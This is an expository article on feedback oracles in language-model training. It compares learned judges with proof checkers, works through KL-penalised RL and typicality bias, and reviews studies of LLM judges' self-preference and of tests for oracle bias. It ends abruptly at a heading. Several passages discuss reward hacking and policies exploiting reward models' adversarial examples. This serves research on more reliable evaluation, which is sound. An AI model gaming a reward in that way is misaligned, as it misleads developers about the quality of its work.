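# Feedback oracles that judge merit rather than familiarity: proof checkers, tests, measurements and their limits

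## What a feedback oracle is and where its verdict comes from

A feedback oracle is any person, program, model or measurement that returns a verdict on an AI system's output, when developers use that verdict to train the system or choose among its outputs. It can be a teacher who grades an essay, a compiler that rejects a faulty program, or the weather on the day that was forecast. Some of the field's literature already uses the word. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, calls a program that verifies answers a "deterministic oracle".

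Developers want the verdict to track merit, meaning the property they care about, such as whether a proof is valid or a program does what its user asked for. How well the verdict tracks merit depends on where it comes from. Some oracles run the program or check the proof step by step. Others are neural networks that learned from examples what good outputs tend to look like, and these may give an output a high score because it looks good.

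Consider two proposed proofs that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The induction proof reads like a textbook, but it is wrong. It checks the case n = 0, assumes that k² + k is even, and then writes (k + 1)² + (k + 1) = (k² + k) + 2k, a sum of two even numbers. The last term should be 2k + 2; for k = 1, the left side is 6 and the right side is 4. The claim is true, but this proof doesn't establish it. The handshake proof is an unusual way to argue about algebra, but it is correct. Suppose n + 1 people are in a room and each shakes hands once with everybody else. Each person holds out a hand n times, so the total for the room is n(n + 1), or n² + n. Every handshake uses two hands, so the total is even.

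### Probability and typicality

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining on a large body of text adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely next words and "refrigerator" is unlikely.

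The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, each conditional on what came before. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) points out that this is only a rule of probability theory and holds for any generative model. A language model is therefore also a probability distribution over complete outputs. The training prior is the distribution over possible outputs that the model learned from its training data.

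Whole-text probabilities are tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) converts an average of 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) to a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing evenly among roughly seven tokens at each step. The best possible value is 1, for a model that assigns probability 1 to every token that occurs, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the worst as infinity. Log-probability falls as a text grows longer, while perplexity is averaged per token, so a long, conventional proof can have both a very low probability and a low perplexity.

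Typicality is how probable an output is under the training prior. It is usually measured by log-probability or perplexity, neither of which measures truth. Suppose the induction proof is 100 tokens long at 2 nats each, except that the model gives the token at the slip a probability of only 1 in 50. The slip invalidates the proof, but it raises the perplexity only from 7.4 to 7.5 because perplexity averages over all the tokens.

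### How a reward shifts the probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a distribution over outputs for each prompt. The policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the oracle scores them, and a parameter update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

Reward alone is a poor goal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that a policy that maximises only expected reward ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring output or outputs, even when the reward is perfect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes a further problem with pass/fail rewards. A policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same reward as a policy that spreads its probability over all the correct answers, so the objective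 favours neither.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for leaving a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model, x for the prompt, y for the output and r for the reward. The objective is then to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over outputs that the policy produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over those same outputs of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), or how much more probable the policy makes its own outputs than the reference model did. The optimum has a simple form:

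π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The new probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines with a Lagrange multiplier. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another must gain nothing, so r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) must have the same value for every output. Solving for π(y) gives the exponential. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists reached it in the 2000s, and people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

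β sets the price of departing from the reference model. When it is large, the policy stays close to what it would have produced anyway. When it is small, differences in reward take over. Suppose the reference model makes the faulty induction proof 30 times as probable as the handshake proof. Suppose also that a learned judge gives the induction proof 0.8 and the handshake proof 0.6, while a proof checker gives them 0 and 1. These numbers are invented, but the formula turns them into odds:

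| Oracle | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned judge (0.8 and 0.6) | 37 to 1 for the induction proof | 222 to 1 for the induction proof |
| Proof checker (0 and 1) | 11 to 1 for the induction proof | 734 to 1 for the handshake proof |

With the checker's rewards, the handshake proof becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below about 0.29. With the judge's rewards, it remains less likely at every β, and lowering β increases the odds against it. An oracle that scored the two proofs equally would leave the odds at 30 to 1 for any β.

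Typicality can thus affect the result through π₀ and, if the oracle rewards familiar-looking outputs, also through r. A perfect checker removes only the influence on r. Dymetman proves that as β approaches 0, the optimum for a pass/fail reward approaches the reference model restricted to the outputs that pass, with their relative odds unchanged. In his toy case, the reference model gives five outputs the probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. In the limit, their probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A correct induction proof would likewise remain more probable than the handshake proof, since both pass.

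Real training doesn't follow the formula closely. Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, as is usual, lowering β tends to concentrate probability on a few passing outputs instead. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it stays small even when the policy drops most of what the reference model would produce. If a policy keeps only outputs that made up a tenth of the reference probability, in their original proportions, its KL divergence is log 10, about 2.3 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.12, against a reward of 1. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this kind of collapse under ordinary penalties, and finds that a very large β penalizes every change, good or bad. Some developers drop the penalty altogether.

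### A judge trained on preferences

A learned judge is a reward model, or a language model acting as a grader, whose verdict comes from trained parameters. The standard way to train one is on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became the main way to tune chat assistants, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy against the reward model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the current method to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues.

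For the prediction step, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference d between their rewards and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The gap of 0.2 in the example would mean that 55 people in 100 prefer the induction proof. With this slight preference, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than seven.

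As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers often build the reward model from the same fine-tuned language model as the policy, adding a layer that outputs a single number. The reward model therefore starts with what the language model learned in pretraining, before it is trained on any comparisons. Whether this skews its scores toward familiar text, and by how much, has to be measured.

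Even a reward model that predicted people's judgments perfectly would predict approval, which is different from merit. Casper and colleagues note that models trained this way can sound confident when they are wrong, and that sounding confident wins approval. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which human evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. A reader who skims the induction proof and approves it without checking the algebra makes the same kind of mistake, and the reward model learns from that approval.

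### A checker that runs a rule

A checker is a program that computes its verdict by fixed rules, execution or comparison, without a learned model. Training against one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on how to train an open language model after pretraining. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) credits the idea to both that report and the earlier DeepSeekMath. Its precursors include methods that trained a model on its own successful reasoning and others that used feedback from running code.

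*Tulu 3* kept the penalised objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For school mathematics, the function extracted the final number from the output and compared it with the known answer. For instructions with a checkable constraint, it tested whether the output met the constraint. About 30,000 prompts came with such a check. Training improved test scores in each targeted area, though the average over all evaluations did not always rise. Adding a reward model's scores to the function's gave worse results than using the function alone. These results come from one set of experiments on models of that time, and they cover tasks where a check was easy to write.

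Reward and β enter the formula only as a ratio. With a reward of 10 and the β of 0.05 that *Tulu 3* settled on for its smaller model, a correct answer gains a factor of e²⁰⁰ over a wrong one, so wrong answers would almost disappear at the theoretical optimum. The developers took their final models from before the end of each run because they had seen that average scores usually fell as a policy moved further from its starting point.

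Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that preference training teaches taste using a learned judge, while RLVR teaches judgment using a program. The contrast is fair as long as the program checks the right thing. A checker that compared only final answers would pass both proofs about n² + n, since both conclude that it is even. A proof checker needs each proof in a formal language and tests every step. It stops at the false equation in the induction proof, and it accepts the handshake proof once somebody has spelled out the counting. It has no record of how proofs usually go, so the handshake proof's use of people in a room doesn't affect the verdict.

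RLVR does not eliminate the risk of reward hacking (scoring well with the oracle without having the merit), although the 2025 survey claims it does because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The survey itself acknowledges that a model's solutions can pass and still fail to generalise, and *Tulu 3* reports over-optimisation on its constraint prompts. A checker applies the criterion somebody wrote down, which may differ from what they meant. Checkers are also limited to tasks for which somebody can write a criterion, and nobody has an adequate one for an open-ended conversation or a short story.

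### Where resemblance helps and where it fails

Familiarity is still some evidence of merit. Most published proofs that look like textbook proofs are right, because people who knew the subject wrote them and others read them. Without any oracle, the model correctly gives "clear" a higher probability than "refrigerator" as a word for the water of Walden Pond. Someone with a hundred candidate proofs and no checker would do well to read the conventional ones first.

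The signal fails when an error is widespread. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but should not assert half the time. The signal also fails when a small error appears in otherwise sound text, as with the false equation. The handshake proof shows the opposite failure, because it is correct but resembles little earlier work.

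All of this is harder for a learned judge when an output is unlike its training data. The judge is trained on people's comparisons of outputs that an earlier version of the model tended to produce, and few of those would resemble the handshake proof. It has to extrapolate to score such an output, and nothing guarantees that it will err on the low side. Korbak and colleagues warn that reward models are open to adversarial examples, outputs that score high for no good reason, and that a policy under training can find and exploit them. The penalty exists partly for this reason. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy on outputs where the reward model is accurate.

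The same penalty also discourages the policy from producing correct outputs that the reference model thought improbable. This matters little if a problem has a familiar solution. But if the only solutions are unlike anything in the data, as may be so for an open problem in mathematics, the policy has to produce outputs of a kind the judge was hardly trained on. A proof checker applies the same rules to those outputs as to a homework exercise, so developers who train against one have less reason to keep the policy close to the reference model.

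## How familiarity enters the verdicts of learned judges

If the people who compare outputs tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, the reward model learns that preference, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They measured it in human ratings and worked out how it would affect training, assuming the reward model reproduces the ratings faithfully.

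Psychologists had reasons to expect a bias toward familiarity long before chatbots existed. People come to like things they have encountered often (the mere-exposure effect), and they tend to think that text is true and well written when it is easy to read. They are also less critical of information that fits what they already believe.

### What training does with the bias

*Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as a sum of merit and typicality:

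r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the reward that the output deserves, π₀ is the reference model and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. There is also a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Under the penalised objective, the best policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Putting the biased reward into that expression produces an extra factor, exp(α log π₀ / β), which is π₀ raised to the power α/β. Together with the π₀ that was already there, this gives

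π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y) / β )

Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and equally good answers keep their original odds. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so if the reference model produces two equally good answers at odds of 9 to 1, training raises the odds to 81 to 1. Halving β would raise them to 729 to 1. Developers lower β to give merit more weight, but with a biased reward this also gives more weight to typicality.

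In the limit, the policy produces only the most typical of the good answers, an outcome researchers call mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answered five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about getting mugged. The model can still produce other jokes. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers at once, with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

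Typicality can also outweigh merit. Suppose the deserved reward is 1 for the handshake proof and 0 for the faulty induction proof, as the proof checker scored them, and the reference model again makes the induction proof 30 times as probable. With the typicality term added, the handshake proof ranks higher only if α + β is below about 0.29. Without the bias, a small enough β was always sufficient, but once α alone exceeds about 0.29, no value of β is. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters doesn't help, since a reward model that fits their preferences better also fits their bias better.

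### Estimating α

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They computed each response's probability under two base models (models with pretraining only) and fitted a Bradley–Terry regression to see whether the more probable response in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

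In *Verbalized Sampling*, a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of being rated more helpful. Going from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one more typical raised a response's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. The estimate of α, the weight of typicality in the ratings, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A second regression, on all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, gave slightly lower values of 0.46 and 0.49.

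This is good evidence that raters reward something correlated with typicality. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. A clearer answer may deserve its higher rating and also be easier to predict, in which case α includes some merit as well as bias.

The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the fitted 0.57 becomes 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, and odds of 9 to 1 become about 10 to 1 rather than 81 to 1. But two 100-token answers at odds of 9 to 1 differ in typicality by only 0.02 nats per token, while one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs is about 0.6 nats per token. A gap of one standard deviation adds about 0.35 to the more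 typical answer's relative reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds in its favour by 33.

A broader check tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The pairs weren't matched for quality, so some of this agreement may reflect merit rather than familiarity. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, and agreement there was about as high as on HelpSteer, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters.

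### Narrow output has other causes

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse. The ratings are stronger evidence for the bias than for this larger claim, because a model's outputs can be too uniform or too varied even when no judge is involved. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the probability that two responses to the same prompt match and divided it by the same probability for human responses. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

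Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models. On opinion surveys, three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where the measure was similarity of program structure, the two Gemma models were too uniform and the two Qwen models too varied. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on human answers by plain imitation. A little fine-tuning sometimes moved a model further from the human level, as with one Qwen model that started close to it on a US survey and reached a ratio of 2.22 before recovering. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model was within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. The researchers also trained small models from scratch on an artificial language, and those trained on the least data were too varied.

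These results concern imitation, so they don't change the estimate of α. But a developer can't conclude from narrow output that the reward caused it.

### Models judging their own outputs

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters as judges. Such a judge has a prior from its training, and text it would have written is generally highly probable under that prior. Researchers therefore looked early on for self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own outputs above others of equal quality.

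Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, 1,000 from each of two datasets. They then showed each model its own summary alongside one by another model or a person, and asked it to pick the better summary in one test and its own in another. All three models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their accuracy at identifying their own summaries above 90 percent. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition, and models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

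Panickssery and colleagues suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it, but acknowledged that the correlation between recognition and preference doesn't prove this. They also had no human verdict on each pair of texts, so some of the preference may have been deserved.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared models' verdicts with human verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them 94.5 percent of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5 percent of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. Three of the eight showed the opposite pattern, agreeing with people more often when people preferred the other model's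 answer.

That figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs behind it. The other 278 pairs probably include many close calls, on which even a fair judge would often disagree with people.

Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity, which bears more directly on typicality. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human raters chose each answer. Most of the six open models favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models behaved the same way in a later test. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most of the judges favoured their own answers no more than other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is mainly a preference for text that the judge finds easy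 to predict. They couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

### How much of the preference is deserved

A judge that picks its own answer may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out in its review of this work that a simple difference in scores can mix bias with quality. Chen and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by using mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they could tell when the judge's own answer deserved to win. Suppose a judge's answer is the better one in 80 pairs out of 100, and the judge picks it in 72 of those and in 10 of the other 20. It has favoured itself in 82 pairs, but only 10 of those verdicts were wrong.

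Even the 10 wrong verdicts may have little to do with who wrote the answer. The judge had got those questions wrong itself, and a model that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They took the pairs in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced that answer with another model's worse answer to the same question, and asked the judge again. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, its earlier votes for itself were not self-preference.

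They applied the control to 37,448 pairs from reproductions of four earlier studies, and only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded it. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 31 percent, 5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some bias remained, particularly in larger models. On the same problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 54 percent, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models kept a significant excess. The effect reversed in the reproduction of the summarisation experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' weaker summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker, so this result depends on its judgment.

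This is strong evidence that earlier studies exaggerated self-preference, but much weaker evidence against typicality bias. A judge that favours predictable text, whoever wrote it, would also favour another model's predictable wrong answer, so the control would subtract that preference along with the guessing.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference using pairs of answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and any two answers within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. Its bias was the rate at which it consistently chose its own answer, minus the corresponding rate for pairs written by other models. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three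 were close to zero. The results ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

Nine of the 20 came out negative, which would not be expected if judges simply rewarded the text they found easiest to predict and that text were usually their own. However, the result depends on using two models to determine which texts are equal in quality. When Yang and colleagues compared this method with the judgments of three human experts on deliberately hard cases, the two agreed on 79.8 percent of pairs.

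Studies disagree about how much labels affect a judge's bias toward its own output. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8 percent. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a clear effect from labels. In one set of results, a judge's own output scored 5.16 on average under its own name and 4.60 under another model's. Other models' output scored 5.09 when it carried the judge's name and 4.52 when it carried the right one. The label made a difference of more than half a point, while the true author made almost none. Familiarity can't explain the label's effect, because the text was the same under both labels.

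### Testing the perplexity explanation

If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the bias should disappear among outputs that a judge can predict equally well. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with nine open-weight judges, using only the most predictable quarter of outputs. In that quarter, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.03 on HealthBench's health questions and 1.48 on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. Perplexity could therefore account for nearly all of the effect on the health questions but not on the programming problems, where the ratio reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own. That higher ratio fits the recognition account better.

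*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines a judge that chose between two answers, sometimes written in different languages. The correlation between the answers' difference in log-perplexity and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity would account for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation in the verdicts. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the other was in Chinese than when both were in English.

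### Whether post-training makes judges worse

Post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) often makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model a more conventional judge, each round of training against such judges could narrow the next. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this change in judging in two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They followed each family from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and then training on preference pairs. At every stage, the model wrote short stories from ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

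Training made the models' stories more predictable, as expected. Measured with the other family's base model, the stories were 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 percent less for Zephyr. But training barely changed how the models judged stories. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated lean toward the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. The upper 95 percent bound on the increase was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Zephyr's base model had no such lean, but OLMo-2's already leaned toward the more predictable story by about 2 points on an average pair, so what lean there was seems to have come from pretraining.

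They found a different problem when they asked which story was more creative. Both base models nearly always chose an intact story over the same words in random order, but every trained model failed this check. One Zephyr model chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. A developer who trained a story-writing model against that judge would be rewarding nonsense that is very unlike conventional prose.

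The experiment covers two small families and only ten prompts. It also tests language models that answer a question about two stories. A reward model fitted to human comparisons, like the kind Zhang and colleagues describe, could behave differently.

Each pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so the judges may have been responding to other differences between the stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix this by producing pairs from a single model that differed in predictability but not in quality, but they couldn't. Raising the sampling temperature made stories less predictable, but it also made some of them incoherent. In one, a river that hasn't existed for centuries is also on the map. Picking out the least predictable of the ordinary stories also lowered quality. When the two authors rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the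 more predictable story in six, so a judge that marks down unpredictable stories may often be right.

### Length, format and flattery

Other surface features also affect verdicts, and some are easy to mistake for familiarity. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked for the more creative story, the trained judges favoured longer stories more than their base models did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, Skywork. Order matters too. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 percent of the time and Llama 2 89 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that a familiar format can raise a judge's marks for unrelated qualities such as accuracy and logic. They had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, which cut self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent in the models with a strong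 bias. Reward models can learn to favour flattery in the same way as typicality. If raters give higher marks to answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to reward agreement.

### How large the effect is

For human raters, the gap of 17 to 19 percentage points between a fairly untypical answer and a fairly typical one is probably a high estimate of familiarity's effect, since some of the typical answers will also have been clearer. There is no comparable figure for model judges. Wataoka and colleagues come closest, but their human raters may share the bias, so the comparison shows only how much stronger it is in models. The cause of self-preference is still disputed. Perplexity, recognition and inability to judge hard questions each explain some of the results, but none explains all of them.

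A judge's small bias can still matter once a developer trains a model against the judge. At Nik Khah and Bahreini's upper bound of about 5 points, a judge would pick one of two equally good stories 55 times in 100. The same preference multiplied the induction proof's odds by more than seven at β = 0.1. At the same β, a one-point bias would raise the odds by only about half. The available experiments can't distinguish a one-point bias from a five-point one.

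Isolating how familiarity affects a learned judge's verdicts would require outputs that differ in typicality but are known to be equally good. Stories are a poor source of such outputs, as Nik Khah and Bahreini found. Proofs and programs are more promising, because a checker can confirm that a conventional solution and an unusual one are both correct before a learned judge scores them.

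## What independence from the training prior requires and how to test for it

If a conventional proof and an unusual one are both correct, an oracle that judges only merit passes them equally often. It also passes either of them more often than it passes a wrong proof. An oracle that does both is independent of the training prior. Write t for how typical an output is. Independence then requires two conditions, one about merit and one about typicality:

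P(pass | good, t) > P(pass | bad, t) at every t

P(pass | good, t) and P(pass | bad, t) do not change with t

Neither the typicality condition nor the merit condition is enough alone. A coin toss meets the typicality condition, since it passes about half of every group, but it carries no information about merit. A judge meets the merit condition if it passes good proofs more often than bad ones at every level of typicality, but it can still be much harder on unusual proofs than on conventional ones.

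The typicality condition compares only outputs of equal merit. Even a perfect proof checker passes conventional proofs more often than unusual ones if a larger share of the conventional ones are correct, so a correlation between verdicts and perplexity is not by itself evidence of bias.

When the typicality condition holds, the true positive rate (TPR, the share of good outputs passed) and the false positive rate (FPR, the share of bad outputs passed) describe the oracle. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verdicts in RLVR, combines these rates in the Youden index, J = TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. The survey also separates random errors, which don't depend on the output once its merit is fixed, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the output, such as its format. The typicality condition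 rules out errors that depend on typicality but allows other systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers.

### A judge that is 92 percent accurate

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 1,000 correct outputs, 90 percent of which look familiar, and 1,000 wrong outputs, 90 percent of which look unusual.

| Outputs | Number | Share the judge passes | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correct | 900 | 95% | 855 |
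| Unusual, correct | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Familiar, wrong | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Unusual, wrong | 900 | 5% | 855 |

The judge is right on 1,840 of the 2,000 outputs, or 92 percent. On the 200 outputs that are unusual but correct or familiar but wrong, it is right on only 130, or 65 percent. A rule that passed everything familiar and rejected everything unusual would get all 200 of those wrong and still score 90 percent on the whole test, so 92 percent accuracy is weak evidence that a judge responds to merit at all.

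The Youden index (J) is also misleading here. Over the whole test, the judge passes 91.5 percent of correct outputs and 7.5 percent of wrong ones, so J is 0.84. But J is only 0.65 among familiar outputs and 0.55 among unusual ones. The overall value is higher than both because familiarity predicts merit in this test set. If the proportions were reversed, so that 90 percent of correct outputs were unusual and 90 percent of wrong ones were familiar, the same judge would be 68 percent accurate.

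Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, helps to locate the judge's fault. It assumes that the judge scores every output and passes those above a threshold, and that the scores of good and bad outputs form two bell curves. The pass rates in the table put the centres of the curves 2.2 standard deviations apart for familiar outputs and 1.9 apart for unusual ones, so the judge tells good from bad about equally well in both groups. But its threshold is 0.6 standard deviations below the midpoint between the centres for familiar outputs and 0.7 above it for unusual ones. The judge's main fault is therefore that it applies a more lenient standard to familiar outputs than to unusual ones.

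### Tests that separate merit from typicality

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers observe during RLVR is not, in general, enough to detect the wrong outputs that a checker accepts. A wrong output that passes earns the same reward as a right one. Someone has to establish the merit of some outputs by other means, and several kinds of test do this with few resources.

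Matched pairs are the most direct test. Each pair contains two outputs of equal merit that differ in typicality, such as the handshake proof and a corrected induction proof. The judge in the table would pass the familiar output 35 percentage points more often than the unusual one when both are correct, and 25 points more often when both are wrong. Roytburg and colleagues matched wrong answers question by question in their control. Matching two models on overall ability would not have been enough, because equally able models can fail on different questions.

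Roytburg and colleagues also explain why a developer should count errors on good and bad outputs separately. In the earlier example, the judge's own answer was better in 80 of the 100 pairs and the judge chose it in 82, so its net bias is only 2 points. But 18 of its verdicts were wrong. It chose its own answer in 10 pairs where the other was better and rejected its own in 8 where the other was worse, and these errors nearly cancel in the net figure.

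To plant an error, the developer breaks one step of a correct output. The result is wrong but hardly less typical, like the faulty induction proof. Planted errors supply the familiar wrong outputs that an ordinary test set may lack, but they can also be too familiar. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) scores how predictable each erroneous step is to a small language model, both in real students' mathematics and in mathematics by language models. The students' mistakes averaged 0.11 and the models' 0.33, so a test that relied on model-made errors would miss many of the surprising ones that people make.

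Another test keeps the answer fixed and changes the text around it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) pairs answers with persuasive explanations, 82 for each question, and shows them to 14 judges that handle both images and text. It measures how often the judges reject wrong answers and, separately, how often they reject right ones. It then uses signal detection theory to find out whether the explanations make a judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or more willing to accept any answer.

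Rewriting answers without changing their meaning can test checkers for the same fault. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) examined four programs that compare final math answers with an answer key. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers using 43 rules, some of which preserve the meaning and some of which change it. Each rule determines whether a program should accept the rewritten answer, so nobody has to label the answers. Over 307,420 verdicts, the programs' acceptance rates for equivalent answers ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 percent. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the pairs.

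None of these programs contains a learned model, but their verdicts still depend on form because each handles only the forms its programmers expected. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93 percent of the failures. The rewriting test also works on learned judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a policy against a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the policy's outputs, 43 percent of its gain in reward disappeared.

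Xin's altered answers revealed a different problem. One program treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01 percent. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Its false positive rate on these answers averaged 16 percent, which doesn't describe either range.

An average can hide an effect of typicality in the same way. The developer can group test outputs by their log-probability per token under the reference model and report both error rates for each group. Unusual outputs may be too scarce for this unless the developer creates some. For example, set and interval notation appeared in only 0.1 percent of the answers in Xin's source datasets, so Xin wrote 2,000 synthetic answers to cover such forms. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, reports that 60 to 65 percent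 of its three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Their other errors included rejecting correct solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. Calculating an error rate for unusual correct solutions would also require knowing how many of them the judges accepted.

### When good outputs are rare

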